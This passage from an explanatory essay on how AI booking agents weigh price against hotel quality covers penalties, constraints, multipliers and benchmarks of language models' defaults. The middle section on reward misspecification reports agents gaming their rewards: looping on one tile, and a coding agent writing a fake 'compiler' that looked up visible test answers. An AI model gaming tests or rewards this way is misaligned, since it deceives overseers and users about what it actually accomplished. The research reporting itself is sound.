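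Noise does less harm when the options' true values are far apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper replaces some simulated figures but keeps the finding that disappointment shrinks as the true values spread out. A higher λ increases the harm because it multiplies the errors in the scores along with the scores. An error of 0.2 points equals $18 for a user at $90 a point and $40 for one at $200, so the users who care most about quality are the most exposed to these errors.

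Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for less reliable estimates. With twenty new hotels, the best displayed score averages about 8.55. An agent that knew such hotels usually deserve about 7.8 might keep a third of the difference between 7.8 and 8.55 and use 8.05, which makes B the top choice again. The agent would need the number of reviews for each hotel, which J does not include.

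### Why rough weights often work anyway

A large body of research suggests that precise weights hardly matter. Its best-known statement is Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In Dawes's terms, a proper linear model adds up several predictors using the weights that best predict some outcome, such as a graduate student's later grades. An improper model gets its weights in some other way, such as by making them all equal. Dawes presents evidence that even improper models predict better than experts' intuition, and calls equal weighting "quite robust" for this purpose. An early report, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, describes various situations in which even random weights beat human judges, as long as each weight had the right sign.

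Researchers call this insensitivity the flat maximum, because accuracy barely changes as the weights move away from the best ones. Some saw it as a problem because it makes rival models hard to tell apart. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that it is useful because it lets people choose whichever model is cheapest to build and easiest to use.

Equal weights succeed partly for a statistical reason. A regression estimates its weights from a limited sample, so it fits some of that sample's noise. Equal weights are a little wrong everywhere, but they don't vary with the sample. *Model complexity*, a textbook chapter that discusses Dawes, attributes much of their success to this tradeoff.

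The other part concerns how the attributes relate to one another. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, works out the case of two attributes measured on comparable scales. If the true weights are w and 1 − w, and ρ is the correlation between the attributes across the options, then the correlation between the true evaluations and those from equal weights is

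r = √[(1 + ρ)/2] / √[1 − 2(1 − ρ)w(1 − w)]

When two attributes are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and one deserves three times the weight of the other, scores that weight them equally still have a correlation (r) of 0.89 with the correctly weighted scores. At five to one, r is 0.83, and it never drops below 0.71 unless ρ is negative. University applicants with high test scores also tend to have high grades, so almost any positive weights rank them in nearly the same order.

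McClelland argues that this reasoning fails for most decisions. Any admissions committee can easily choose between an applicant who is strong on both measures and one who is weak on both. The difficult choices are between applicants who are strong on one measure and weak on the other. Once the options that are worse on both attributes are removed, any remaining option that is better than another on one attribute is worse on the other, so the two attributes are negatively correlated. McClelland puts this correlation between −0.7 and −1.0 for typical problems. It was −0.87 between quality and cheapness among eight cars, and −0.98 between two desirable properties of the bullets that the Denver police were considering, a case Dawes uses to illustrate equal weights. Among hotels A to D, the correlation between cheapness and review score is −0.96.

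The formula gives very different answers at such values. When ρ is −0.93 and the true weights are three to one, equal weights account for only 12.4% of the variation in the person's evaluations. At the same ρ, once the larger weight passes 0.58, ignoring the other attribute accounts for more of the variation than weighting the two equally.

That makes equal weights look worse than they are, because an agent only needs to pick one good option, not rank them all correctly. For this reason, McClelland notes, correlation is not strictly the right test. Suppose the available options lie on one of the paper's curves, x₁² + x₂² = 1, where x₁ and x₂ rate the two attributes from 0 to 1, and the user's weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The best option rates 0.95 and 0.32, for a value of 0.79. Equal weights select the option that rates 0.71 on both attributes, for a value of 0.71, which is 89% of the best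 attainable value. Ignoring the less important attribute is better than equal weights only when the larger weight exceeds 0.71, well above 0.58.

Smaller weight errors on this curve lose very little value. Weights of 0.70 and 0.30 lose about a third of one percent. When options lie close together along a smooth curve, a small weight error moves the choice only a little, so the regret bound multiplies two small numbers and the loss shrinks with the square of the error. This no longer holds if the curve straightens into a line. On x₁ + x₂ = 1, equal weights leave every option tied, and an agent that breaks the tie badly can book an option worth 0.25 to this user when one worth 0.75 was available.

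Dawes and McClelland are both right about their own cases, and a hotel booking shares features with each. Dawes's result depends on comparable scales. *Robustness of equal weights* (2013) quotes Daniel Kahneman's summary of the result, which includes making the predictors comparable, for example by converting them to standard scores or ranks. If a developer skips that step and adds raw dollars to raw points with equal weight, λ is 1 and the agent books A for nearly everyone. If the developer makes the scales comparable for the four hotels, equal weighting amounts to about $87 a point and the agent books B. That happens to suit a user who values a point at $90, but a user who values it at $200 should get D and loses $50.

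The two cases also differ in what makes a weight correct. A university can use its students' grades to check which weights predicted them best, but no later outcome can show that a user was wrong to value a review point at $200. An agent that replaces that number with an average has therefore made an error, even if the average works well for a thousand other users.

### Wrong weights in trained agents

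Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it try actions and giving it a numerical reward, so the reward takes the place of a written objective. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested wrong rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting policy in an epidemic, managing a patient's blood sugar and playing an Atari video game. In each task, they trained agents on a flawed reward, called the proxy, and also recorded the true reward.

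They sorted the flaws into three types. A misweighted proxy has the right terms but the wrong relative weights, like J with λ at 45. An ontological error replaces the intended quantity with a different one, as if an agent judged comfort by the number of stars. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing over too small a part of the problem, such as the price of only the first night of a three-night stay.

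Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt also varied the agents' capability by changing model size, training length, the precision of actions and the noise in observations. More capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true one. Sometimes the change was abrupt. In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars where a side road joined a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller models merged their cars into the traffic, but models above a certain size held theirs back on the side road, which kept the highway fast and left the drivers behind them stuck.

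The hotel menu suggests how regret can jump even when the reward stays the same. An agent that can find only ordinary hotels books A at λ = 45, with a regret of $48. A slightly better searcher also finds the hostel, and the regret rises to $133. The weight error is the same, but it matters more for the hostel. Tests on the weaker agent would have given no warning of this, which is why the 2022 paper treats such jumps as a monitoring problem and proposes detecting unusual behaviour directly.

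Those agents were neural networks trained for a single task. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with LLM agents, varying both the reward weights and the agent's capability. In the closest attempt, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of simple grid puzzles into text. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. They trained four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. The untrained models showed no gap between the two rewards, but a gap opened during training at every size.

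In the puzzle called Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction and is supposed to complete laps. The two larger models learned to step on and off a single tile, and ended with about 22 observed points and close to zero hidden points. A much larger model, with no training on the puzzle, ran proper laps and earned 24 observed and 48 hidden points. The two behaviours earned almost the same observed reward, so the trained models kept the one they found first. This failure is closer to a missing term in the reward than to a wrong weight.

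The effect of model size also differed from the 2022 pattern. In a puzzle where a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present, most of the 7-billion-parameter runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10, while the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. Hidden reward rose with size, and the gap between the two rewards stayed at roughly 15 points. The comparison is rough because the largest model's runs on this puzzle stopped before training had fully settled.

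Programming agents show the opposite trend from the one in 2022. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined the features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models, as ranked by a general multiple-choice exam, had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden pass rates, though the gap never reached zero. The gap was wider on larger tasks. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the program. Some agents cheated, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. Others may just have written programs whose parts did not work together, which also adds to the gap.

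The two trends are compatible if the effect of capability depends on whether the intended behaviour or the exploit is harder. Only the larger traffic models found the strategy of holding cars back on the side road, so capability made things worse. In programming, a system that works is harder to build than one that only passes the visible tests, so capability helps. Capability could help or hurt a booking agent, because a better searcher is more likely to find both B and a hostel that a wrong λ makes attractive.

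*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) provides the clearest sign of something like a switch point in language models. In the study, small models could earn reward either by solving problems properly or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Some models settled into solving problems properly and later went back to the exploit. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step, using caps from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner the models returned to the exploit. The researchers also tested two models on easier problems with no cap. Phi-4-mini never went back to the exploit, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems correctly, still did. The scoring flaw was there throughout, and the models' behaviour changed with how much reward they earned by solving problems properly.

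## Penalties, thresholds and hard limits

No value of λ makes the agent book C, yet a user could reasonably want it. Such a user would pay at least $200 a point to get from 8.2 to 8.5, but no more than $100 a point to get from 8.5 to 9.0. J can't represent this preference because it penalizes every point below 9 at the same rate.

A graph of price against shortfall shows why no single rate selects C. At C's shortfall of 0.5, the straight line from B to D is at $221.25, which is $18.75 below C's price. A traveller who books B on five trips out of eight and D on the other three pays $221.25 on average and gets the same average score as C. The average J of those trips is therefore $18.75 below C's J at every λ. B and D can't both be worse than their average, so at every λ at least one of them beats C.

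*A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) argues geometrically that, in general, varying the weights finds options in every part of the Pareto-efficient set only if the curve those options form is convex. Here, that means no hotel lies above a line joining two others. The university lecture notes *Decision Methods and Models* call an efficient option that no weights select "unsupported", and say such options generally exist when the number of options is finite. Trying more values of λ doesn't find them. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a study of designing the shapes of mechanical parts, makes this point about its own weighted sums.

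An LLM that turns a user's words into an objective has the same problem. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes an agent that translates each request into one of several forms of objective and passes it to a solver. However well the LLM interprets the request, the agent can only return options that one of those forms can select. If the weighted sum were the only form, a user who wanted C could not get it by rewording the request.

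### A penalty that grows faster than the shortfall

Squaring the shortfall brings C within reach. The objective becomes price + μ × (shortfall)², with μ as the new weight.

| Hotel | Squared shortfall | μ = 15 | μ = 60 | μ = 170 | μ = 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | $180.00 | $360.00 | $800.00 | $1,000.00 |
| B | 0.64 | $189.60 | $218.40 | $288.80 | $320.80 |
| C | 0.25 | $243.75 | $255.00 | $282.50 | $295.00 |
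| D | 0 | $290.00 | $290.00 | $290.00 | $290.00 |

The choice changes from A to B at a μ of about 17.9, to C at about 153.8 and to D at 200. C can be the best choice because the rate per point now falls as the score rises. At μ = 170, a small improvement is worth $272 a point at B's score, $170 a point at C's and almost nothing just below a score of 9.

B also wins over a wider range of weights under the squared penalty. The highest μ that selects B is 8.6 times the lowest, whereas the highest λ that selects it is only 2.75 times the lowest, so a rough guess at the weight is more likely to be good enough. The squared penalty is also better at excluding very cheap, bad hotels. Under the linear penalty, the $25 hostel with a score of 5.0 wins whenever λ is below 47.5, just short of the 50 at which B takes over from A. Under the squared penalty, it wins only when μ is below 7.9, less than half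 of the 17.9 at which B takes over.

A change of scale does more damage, however. When the agent moves to a site that scores out of five instead of ten, the shortfalls halve but their squares fall to a quarter, so the developer has to multiply μ by four to keep the penalty the same. If μ stays at 60, it has the same effect as 15 did on the old scale, and the agent books A, which is $141.60 worse than B for this user.

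Another form counts only the worse of the two gaps. Suppose the agent minimises the larger of (price − $120) and λ × shortfall. At λ = 200 this gives 400 for A, 160 for B, 120 for C and 170 for D, so C wins. *On the Computation of the Efficient Frontier in Advanced Sparse Portfolio Optimization* (2025) gives its own small example of an efficient option that no weighted sum selects, and notes that forms of this kind can in theory reach every efficient option. The drawback is that the smaller gap has no effect on the result. A hotel at C's price with a score of 8.9 would also get 120, so the agent would have no reason to prefer it to C. MacCrimmon (1968), in *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, a survey written for the RAND Corporation, objects in the same way to the related rule of judging each option by its worst attribute. Under that rule, an option that is outstanding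 on all but one attribute can lose to one that is mediocre on all of them.

### Hard limits

Many users would rather state a limit than a rate. "The cheapest hotel with a score of at least 8" selects B, and raising the limit to 8.3 selects C. The right limit can select any efficient hotel on the menu, because the agent books A for limits up to 7.0, B up to 8.2, C up to 8.5 and D up to 9.0.

Setting a limit doesn't require stating an exchange rate between the terms, but the choice of limit still affects what the user pays. Moving it from 8.2 to 8.3 costs the user $60, and the request doesn't show whether they would have agreed to that.

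The problem is clearest when an option narrowly misses the limit. Suppose the search also finds hotel G, which costs $125 and scores 7.9. With a limit of 8, the agent ignores G and books B, paying $55 more for 0.3 of a point. For a user who values a point at $90, G's price plus the penalty for its score is $125 + $99 = $224, compared with $252 for B, so booking B gives a regret of $28. G's shortfall of 0.1 may also be measurement error. If displayed scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, a hotel whose true score is 8.1 will show less than 8 about 31% of the time.

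(With G on the list, B becomes unsupported. B beats G only when λ is above 183, and by then D beats B. A user who really does want the cheapest hotel above 8 now needs a limit to get it.)

A limit also rules out any option that misses it, however good that option is on everything else. In MacCrimmon's example, a planner chooses among three weapon systems by setting a minimum for each of six attributes. The planner rejects one system because it misses four of the minimums, although it has by far the fastest delivery time. MacCrimmon recommends using such limits to shorten the list and other methods to make the final choice.

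Sometimes no option meets a user's request. For example, nothing on this menu scores at least 8.5 and costs $200 or less. *ATLAS* (2025), which treats travel planning as a constraint satisfaction problem, calls such a request unsatisfiable. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) includes a prompt for this situation. The prompt tells the model why the constraints can't all hold and asks it to collect more information or suggest changes to the constraints.

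Choosing which limit to relax again requires an exchange rate between price and score. Raising the budget by $40 allows C, and lowering the minimum score by 0.3 allows B, which is $60 cheaper than C. The user should take C only if they value those 0.3 points at more than $60. An agent that relaxes one of the limits without asking makes that judgment for the user. A penalty always leaves the agent with an answer, but this can be a fault. If every hotel on the list is terrible, the agent still books the least bad one under J.

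### Strict priorities

A user may also rank the terms, as in "the best-reviewed hotel, and the cheapest if there's a tie". Among A to D this selects D. If a hotel with a score of 9.1 appears at $600, the agent books that instead, paying $310 more for a tenth of a point. With price first, it books A at $120 even if a hotel scoring 9.0 costs $121. The second term counts only when options tie exactly on the first, which rarely happens with prices and scores, so the agent usually ignores even large gains on the second term.

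In *MOAE*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents attempt each request in TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning tasks, seven times, revising the agent's instructions between attempts. They scored each attempt on how well the plan met the request, how soundly the agent had worked, and how much untrusted text from its tools had influenced it, which they treated as a safety risk. With Gemma-4-31B-it, choosing the safest attempt cut the risk score from 0.304 for an ordinary single run to 0.063, but it also lowered the task score from 0.748 to 0.650.

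Their main selection rule combined limits with a ranking. It ruled out any attempt that scored worse than the first on task or safety, then ranked the rest by quality of work, safety and task score, in that order. Although the task score ranked last, it rose to 0.844, with a risk of 0.208, because the limit kept it from falling below the first attempt's score and the search had found better plans.

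Jiang and colleagues also ran a search that weighted the three scores equally and kept a new attempt only if it raised the weighted sum. This search ended with lower task scores than their own method on all three models they tried. Seven independent attempts made without a weighted sum also had lower task scores than their method, but higher ones than the weighted search. The weighted search may therefore have done badly because it discarded useful attempts too early. They do not claim that their method beats every choice of weights.

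Software often imitates a strict priority order with very large weights. The documentation for Lumix, an optimisation tool, assigns a weight of 10⁶ to the first priority, 10⁵ to the second and 10⁴ to the third, so that higher priorities "effectively dominate". Whether they do depends on the units. If "score at least 9" comes first and "price at most $120" second, measured in points and dollars, a point counts ten times as much as a dollar. λ is then $10, and the agent books A, the hotel with the worst score. Among these four hotels, it books D only if a point counts more than 137.5 times as much as a dollar, and a list with closer scores can require a higher ratio.

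### Weights set in advance and weights that adjust

Suppose the user requires a score of at least 8.3 and the developer tries to enforce it through λ. At λ = 90 the agent books B, which misses the limit. The developer raises λ until the limit holds, at 137.5, but the agent then skips C, which meets the limit for $240, and books D for $290. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* explains that, for problems made up of yes-or-no choices, weights of this kind find only solutions at the corners of a convex shape, and C is not at a corner. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one, though it may not find one for every problem. Here it finds D, the cheapest hotel with a score of at least 9.0, although the user asked for at least 8.3.

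A penalty on the violation alone works better here. If the agent minimises price + k × max(0, 8.3 − score), it chooses C for any k above 600. But that threshold depends on the list. If a hotel with a score of 8.29 is added at $100, k has to exceed 14,000 for the agent to reject it. No penalty fixed in advance can guarantee the limit on every list, since a hotel can always miss it by less or cost less.

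The alternative is to let the weight respond to the results. Mathematicians call such a weight a multiplier. After each booking, the program updates it by

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (8.3 − score of the booked hotel))

where η sets the size of the step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint: it rises while the system breaks the limit and can fall once the system is safely within it. The developer specifies the limit, and the program finds the weight.

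On this menu, with η at 20 and λ starting at 90, the agent books B 24 times while λ climbs by 2 each time. At λ = 138 it books D, and λ drops by 14. From then on it books B seven times for every D. The average score is exactly 8.3 and the average price is $193.75, well below the price of C. But seven guests in eight get a hotel below the limit. If the limit applies to each booking, the multiplier has failed, and removing A and B from the list would have worked.

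### The case for constraints in training

When training a neural network, there is no such list to filter, so the choice between a fixed weight and an adjusted one matters more. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that developers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They criticize adding the constrained quantity to the training objective with a fixed coefficient. Their criticism does not cover penalties that apply only to violations, like the one with k.

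They argue that no coefficient can reach some solutions. In their example, they minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x staying below a limit between 0 and 1. With a coefficient below 1, the penalised problem has its minimum at π/2, which violates the limit. With a coefficient above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is further below the limit than necessary. The correct answer lies between the two, where sin x equals the limit.

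They also argue that coefficients are hard to tune, because a coefficient sets a trade-off between terms, while the developer wants one term to reach a specific level. In their test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest overshot, raising it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for updating a multiplier, 15 hit the target. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the nearest coefficient that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a working coefficient between 1 and 2.15.

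Their remaining argument is that hard limits improve accountability, because relaxing a stated limit is a visible change, whereas lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement just as much but looks like routine tuning. For example, if a travel company's policy requires free cancellation and the developer writes it as a $30 penalty, the agent will break the policy whenever that saves more than $30, even though nobody decided to allow it.

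Ramirez and colleagues discuss five objections. The most important for hotels is that many quantities are preferences with no natural threshold, so a limit sets a sharper cutoff than the user would. They accept this and recommend penalties for preferences. They also accept that fixed penalties are simple and often adequate, but reply that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. Another objection is that a constraint met in training may fail on new data, and they answer that penalties have the same weakness.

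The best-supported objection is that constrained problems can be hard to solve. In the cosine example, the plain multiplier method doesn't converge unless its updates are damped. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies one mathematical cause. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier jumps from one extreme to the other as the cost crosses its limit, even when the cost is known exactly. In *OSIL* (2026), an adaptive weight was sensitive to its own setting, but training with it consistently produced safer behaviour than training with a fixed weight. That test used one simulated task, with five runs per setting. Adjusting the weight during training therefore still requires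 tuning, but the problem is usually milder because a bad step size doesn't change the target.

An agent choosing from search results rarely needs any of this, because it can remove the hotels that break a requirement and apply penalties to the rest. Ramirez and colleagues give similar advice for problems where a program can enforce the limits directly.

### When more stops being better

In J, scores above 9 earn no extra credit. Suppose a developer removes this cap by writing price − λ × score, and the search finds a hotel with a score of 9.8 for $360. At λ = 200, the new formula gives −$1,600 for this hotel and −$1,510 for D. The agent books the more expensive hotel, and a user who needed only a 9 pays an extra $70.

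The error can be much larger for attributes with a wide range. Suppose the user needs an internet connection of 50 megabits per second for a video call, and the developer subtracts $0.20 from J for every megabit. B offers 100 megabits, so at λ = 90 its total is 180 + 72 − 20 = $232. Another hotel with the same score charges $340 and offers 1,000 megabits, so its total is 340 + 72 − 200 = $212. The agent books it, and the user pays $160 more for speed they can't use. A $150 hotel with a score of 6.0 and the same fast connection would also beat B, with a total of $220, because an uncapped term can make up for a bad result on any other term. Counting only the first 50 megabits removes both errors.

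Some attributes have a best amount, and more or less than that is worse. A traveller may want a hotel close to the station but not above the platforms. MacCrimmon's survey allows for this because it requires only that the user can rank an attribute's values, not that higher values are better. A penalty on the distance from the best amount, in either direction, represents this kind of preference.

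The drawback of a cap is that it gives no credit for scores above the target. If two hotels each charge $290 and score 9.0 and 9.6, J is the same for both, and the agent may book either. Most users would take the better one. A small credit above the target, such as $5 a point, breaks the tie without making the agent pay much for extra points the user hardly cares about.

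## How agents weigh price and quality when the user does not say

When a user gives the agent neither a λ nor a limit, the model's default preference determines how much of the user's money the agent spends on quality. Kireyev built the *PriceBench* benchmark to measure these defaults.

The benchmark uses the profiles of 179 real hotels in New York, with prices from $45 to $1,650 a night. It has 3,600 tasks, half with a choice between two hotels and half with a choice among three. Each hotel has ten attributes. Its star rating, neighbourhood, chain and amenities never change. Its price, room type, cancellation terms, breakfast, review score and number of reviews vary a little each time it appears. Each pair of hotels comes up four times, so the model compares the same two hotels at different prices and scores.

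The only context in the prompt is that the model is booking one night in New York. The hotels appear as cards like those on a booking site, and the model must choose one by letter. Kireyev tested 28 models from eight companies and ran each task twice, swapping the order of the hotels the second time.

The main analysis uses the tasks with two hotels. It fits a logit model, a standard tool for inferring weights from choices, to each language model's answers:

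Pr(first hotel) = σ(c + a × (ln p₁ − ln p₂) + b × (s₁ − s₂) + …)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, s₁ and s₂ are the two review scores, and the dots stand for similar differences in the other attributes. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, a total of 2 gives 88% and a total of −2 gives 12%. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. If lower prices and better reviews make the LLM more likely to choose a product, a is negative and b is positive.

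The constant c captures any tendency to pick the first hotel regardless of what it offers. This tendency doesn't distort the other coefficients because every pair appears in both orders.

### Models that book whatever comes first

Five of the 28 models chose almost entirely by position. Llama 3.2 1B chose the first listing every time, Mistral 7B 99.5% of the time, Qwen3 0.6B 98.5%, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B both 88.2%. Kireyev calls these models position-locked and leaves them out of the estimates because their choices give little information about how they weigh price and quality.

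All five are small open models, but size doesn't fully explain the problem, because some smaller models did respond to the attributes. When Kireyev let the models sample their answers instead of always giving the most likely one, four of the five still took the first listing at least 89% of the time. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, fell to 52%, but its choices then depended little on the hotels.

The other 23 models also vary in how often they choose the first listing. In an earlier web edition of the benchmark, Kireyev reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it very close to 50% of the time, while Qwen3 models chose it only about 20% of the time, favouring the later one. Mistral-Nemo 12B, at 80.7%, only just counted as responsive. On a further set of tasks with five hotels, it chose the first one 55.5% of the time, compared with 20% for an even spread.

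### From coefficients to dollars per point

GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, has a price coefficient of −2.47 and a review coefficient of 4.94. If a hotel's review score rises by a tenth of a point, the total inside σ rises by 0.494. To cancel this, ln p must rise by 0.494 / 2.47 = 0.2, which is roughly a 20% increase in price, since small changes in ln p approximate percentage changes. At $250 a night, that is a $50 increase for a tenth of a point, or $500 a point.

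The general formula is

willingness to pay = (b / |a|) × $250

The dollar value of a point depends on the reference price, here $250, because price enters the model as a logarithm and the model responds to percentage changes. At a price of $180, the same coefficients give $360 a point. The formula gives a rate for small improvements, but under the logit model an entire extra point would justify raising the price from $250 to about $1,850, because ln p would have to rise by 2 to offset it.

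Willingness to pay is one coefficient divided by another, so it reflects a model's taste but not how consistently the model chooses. All of a model's coefficients are larger when it chooses more consistently, and the division cancels this out. Qwen3 30B-A3B has a willingness to pay of $511, almost the same as GPT-5.4 Nano's, but a price coefficient of only −0.40. For a choice between B and D from the four-hotel menu, with all other attributes equal, the fitted formula predicts that GPT-5.4 Nano will choose D 94% of the time and Qwen3 30B-A3B only 61% of the time.

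For 20 of the models, both coefficients were precise enough to give a meaningful ratio. Their willingness to pay for a review point ranged from $68 to $1,071, with a median of $269. The difference showed up in their bookings, with GPT-5.4 paying an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini paying $393 on identical two-hotel tasks.

### The defaults on the four-hotel menu

These estimates are in dollars per point, like λ. If we used them as λ in J, GPT-5.4 ($107) would book B, because its estimate falls between the menu's switch points of $50 and $137.50. GPT-5.4 Mini ($222) and GPT-5.4 Nano ($500) would book D, because their estimates are above both switch points.

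This is only approximate, because J values a point at the same dollar amount at every price and the logit formula does not. If we apply the logit formula directly to the menu, A and B tie when b/|a| equals ln(180/120)/1.2, or 0.34, which is about $84 a point at the reference price. B and D tie at about $149. The bookings for the three GPT-5.4 models stay the same, but those for two other models change.

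| Model | Dollars per point (95% interval) | Booking by J | Booking by the logit formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $68 (59–78) | B | A |
| GPT-5.4 | $107 (94–121) | B | B |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $139 (122–157) | D | B |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $222 (203–246) | D | D |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $500 (446–572) | D | D |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,071 (819–1,574) | D | D |

Sixteen of the 20 models would book hotel D according to J, and 15 would according to the logit formula. A user who values a point at $90 loses $38 each time an agent books D. A developer who replaces GPT-5.4 with the cheaper GPT-5.4 Mini to save on running costs would therefore change which hotel the agent books, and the user would pay $110 more a night.

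### Capability and the direction of the trade-off

More capable models chose more consistently. Among the 18 responsive models with a score on a public index of general capability, that score had a correlation of 0.63 with how well the logit model explained their choices. Willingness to pay had no significant correlation with the index, however Kireyev grouped the models. The estimates ran from −0.35 to +0.03, and with so few models a moderate link could go undetected. In the GPT-5.4 family, the largest model had the lowest willingness to pay, but this is only one family.

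Trading price against quality at a consistent rate helps the user only if the rate matches the user's own. A model that always values a point of quality at $500 will overspend for someone who values it at $90, and its consistency will make it look dependable.

The models' defaults also include brand preferences that the user never mentioned. Of the 23 responsive models, 11 favoured all five hotel chains in the data over independent hotels with the same price and measured quality. The largest effect was GPT-5.4's coefficient of 2.17 for Wyndham, which means that a hotel's odds of being booked were almost nine times higher if it belonged to that chain. Location explained part of this effect. When Kireyev controlled for neighbourhood, the coefficient fell to 1.23, which still more than triples the odds. Models from the same company were no more alike in their brand preferences than models from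 different companies.

### Whether the defaults are too high

Kireyev converted published research on human hotel guests into the same unit, dollars per review point at $250 a night. Studies of how posted prices move with review scores give about $2 to $22. Studies of actual bookings give zero to about $30 for a point gained on one platform, or $61 for a point gained on several. The lowest figure for any model, $68, is higher than all of these. The user in the running example, at $90, is also above the human range and by this comparison cares unusually much about reviews. Most of the human figures are below $50, where J selects A.

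The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because posted prices depend on what hotels offer as well as on what guests want. Human guests also have to search through listings and spend their own money, whereas the models were shown every attribute and had no budget. A direct test would be to give the *PriceBench* tasks to people, which nobody has done yet.

The dollar figures also depend on how the prompt presents the choice. Kireyev retested six models, making four changes to the prompt one at a time. The table shows the results for four of the models, in dollars per review point.

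| Prompt | Gemma2 9B | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $70 | $212 | $462 | $1,020 |
| Price listed first | $98 | $173 | $465 | $1,406 |
| Attributes as structured data | $43 | $253 | $619 | no estimate |
| Booking for a "value-conscious" client | $215 | $427 | $748 | $1,063 |
| Reasoning before the answer | $37 | $176 | $281 | $147 |

(The originals differ slightly from the earlier figures because the retest used fewer tasks.)

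Under J, these changes alone would move Gemma2 9B from A to B to D. Mentioning a value-conscious client raised the estimate for all six models, though a developer trying to save the client money would expect it to fall. The models may have taken "value" to mean quality for the price. Reasoning in words before answering lowered the estimate for all five models tested that way.

The ranking of the models was steadier. It stayed close to the original under the first three changes, with rank correlations of at least 0.89, but less so when the models reasoned first. *PriceBench* is therefore better evidence of which models lean more towards quality than of how much a model will pay in a finished product. A real booking agent has a system prompt from its developer, searches with tools, sees more than a few hotels and may exchange several messages with the user. The benchmark has none of these,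 though a small set of its tasks offers five hotels instead of two. On those tasks, the weights estimated from pairs predicted the exact hotel chosen 42–52% of the time, against 20% by chance, so they carry over to a longer list, but imperfectly.

### A second measurement, with five hotels

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, used a different method and mostly different models. They asked twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels, all with four stars and near the city centre. They ran 3,024 trials per model and assigned each hotel's rating, price, number of reviews and other attributes at random. Because of the random assignment, hotels rated 4.7 out of 5 and hotels rated 3.9 are alike on average in everything else, so the difference in how often the models recommend them is the effect of the rating.

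That difference was 31.6 percentage points. Charging $249 instead of $129 lowered the chance of a recommendation by 30.0 points. An environmental certificate added 11.6 points, and having 2,100 reviews instead of 45 added 8.3. A note that management replies to reviews had no measurable effect.

To convert these effects into money, Baig and colleagues divided the price effect by the price difference. A 30-point effect over $120 is 0.25 points per dollar, which makes the better rating worth about $126 a night. The gap between 3.9 and 4.7 out of 5 is 1.6 points out of 10, so each point on the scale used for hotels A to D is worth about $79. At that rate, J selects B.

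This is well below *PriceBench*'s median of $269, but the two studies' results are closer than that gap suggests. At the audit's middle price of $189, the *PriceBench* formula gives $81 a point for GPT-5.4, $90 for GPT-4.1 Mini and $105 for Claude Haiku 4.5. *PriceBench*'s high median comes largely from small models that respond weakly to price. The audit also averages across all its models, which hides differences between them. The effect of the environmental certificate, for example, ranged from almost nothing in one model to 29.9 points in another.

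Converting to dollars through a single average slope is also rough here, because neither price nor rating has a constant effect. The first $60 of extra price lost a hotel 21.4 points, and the next $60 only 8.7. Raising the rating from 3.9 to 4.3 added 10.1 points, and raising it from 4.3 to 4.7 added about twice as much, 21.6. The squared penalty that selected C curves the opposite way from these models' average default, so a developer who chooses it corrects the shape of that default as well as its level.

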